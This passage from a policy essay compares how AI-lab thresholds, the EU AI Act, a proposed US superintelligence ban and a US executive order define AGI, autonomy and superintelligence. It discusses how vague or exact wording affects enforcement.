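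A threshold based on expectations gives the company time to prepare, but it is harder for outsiders to check, especially when the evidence is confidential. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold depends on what has already happened. In October it reported no significant speed-up, which suggests it hadn't crossed that threshold. The two companies could be at the same stage and still give different answers about whether they have crossed their thresholds.

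### Two definitions in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers independence and breadth in separate definitions. It defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that works out from its input how to produce results such as predictions, text or decisions. The Act's introductory notes describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. Because the levels can vary, a system needs little autonomy to qualify. Chatbots, coding agents and programs that rank job applicants are all AI systems under the Act, and the legal duties that apply depend mostly on how they are used. Ranking job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk.

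A "general-purpose AI model" is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition doesn't mention autonomy, so it would cover the answer-only system discussed earlier. Its developer would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained only to play chess would fall outside the definition even if its training used more operations than that.

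Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

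Computing power becomes a worse guide as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data and number of users.

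One criterion on that list covers both breadth and independence. It includes how many tasks a model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can access. This comes closer than any other rule described here to addressing the combination that worries Aguirre. But the annex sets no threshold and doesn't specify how to weigh many tasks against little autonomy, so the result depends on the Commission's judgment.

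The Act is weaker on models that companies use only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. These models are also the most likely to speed up a developer's own research.

### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

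The word "match" means that the ban on superintelligence would also cover AGI, because a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks would be an AGI under most definitions in this field. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the test as exceeding human cognitive ability, which is a much higher bar. Sanders justified the bill by warning of a system that "could act independently of human control", but the first definition doesn't require a system to act. The second does, because it involves carrying out a plan.

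The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and then to get federal approval before deploying their models. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

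The bill would also outlaw systems that are not yet superintelligent. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for internal use. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

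Reason argues that this would ban today's frontier models. People might dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors have said that current models can automate research. A narrower reading would require a system to automate the whole process. METR found that people still directed the most important work at Anthropic, so under that reading the ban would not cover current models unless a court decided that they "greatly accelerate" research. The sponsors' own description makes the broader reading easier to defend.

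In November Casar suggested a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. The existing bill uses that term once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. The shorter bill would need a definition even more, since Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu has used the term for AI that merely helps scientists build its successors. Without a definition, the ban might cover every AI company whose engineers use a coding agent.

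### A new name for the same definition

In an executive order signed on 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new name applies regardless of how capable a model is.

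The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" kept the definition of AI in an existing statute, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, from the law firm Wiley, and Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives", so a program that recommends films can count as super intelligence under the order. The wording fits poorly with the most independent system imaginable, one that chose its own final goals, because people wouldn't have defined its objectives.

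The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in December some agencies were still using the old term and there was confusion about what the new one meant. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. A contractor that reads "SI" in a federal document now has to know who wrote it to tell which meaning is intended. If Congress took up the Sanders bill, it would debate a ban on artificial superintelligence while the government used nearly the same name for ordinary software.

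### Which rules work on a model today?

| Rule | Breadth | Independence | Computing power | Usable on a given model now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft definition (2019) | Yes | Yes | No | Only by judgment, and no longer relevant to payments |
| Reported profit test (2023) | No | No | No | Only with a profit forecast |
| Company thresholds for automation | Within AI research | Yes | No | Yes, with internal testing |
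| Company thresholds for acceleration | No | No | No | Hard to pin on one model |
| EU "AI system" | No | Yes, at a low level | No | Yes |
| EU general-purpose model | Yes | No | In the guidelines | Yes |
| EU systemic risk | Yes | Among the Annex XIII criteria | Yes | Yes, if the training figure is known |
| US bill, superintelligence | Yes | In one of two definitions | No | Disputed |
| US bill, AI research as a precursor | No | Only for "automate" | No | Disputed |
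| US "Super Intelligence" order | No | No | No | Yes, for nearly all AI |

An acceleration threshold is hard to apply to one model because it is defined by the progress of a whole company. If six models and a new training method all contributed to the acceleration, no single model has met the threshold.

### Vague wording and its alternatives

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave some terms open. Nobody in 2019 could have written a list of tests that would still separate ordinary models from exceptional ones in 2026, because the best models pass benchmarks within a year or two. Exact rules also show people how to avoid them. The 1994 US assault weapons ban identified many guns by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and sold very similar rifles. A developer could likewise stop training just below a limit on computation, or divide one capable agent into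 several models that each comply with the rules.

Vague terms can also become clearer with use. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to so many accidents that drivers and doctors have a fair idea of what it requires. AGI has no similar body of past decisions. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft called for one decision about one event, so the panel would have had no earlier cases to guide it.

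Vagueness is hardest to defend in criminal law. People need to know what is illegal before they act, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell them. Whether something "could lead to" superintelligence is a poor basis for a prison sentence, because almost any improvement in AI could lead to it. Reason adds that the bill penalizes reckless as well as intentional violations, so a researcher might be prosecuted for misjudging what a model could do. Prosecutors would also have wide discretion over which companies to pursue.

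Some proposals are even harder to test. Sherman, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would extend a definition in a US bill to AI that "may possess" indicators of self-awareness or ambition. Those words suggest final goals, which are a real concern, but the experiments on idle agents show how hard it is to tell a lasting ambition from a response to a prompt. By contrast, a June 2026 executive order, described in Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal departments to build classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities. Such tests can be exact, but they aren't designed to measure generality, and because they are secret, a developer may not know where the line is.

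The EU's approach to systemic risk is a reasonable compromise. A numerical threshold settles most cases quickly, the Commission can add a model that falls below it, and a developer can contest the result. The approach still gives officials considerable discretion, which is easier to accept when the consequence is extra testing than when it is a prison sentence. For a permanent ban, lawmakers would need to name the abilities they want to prevent and say how to test for them.
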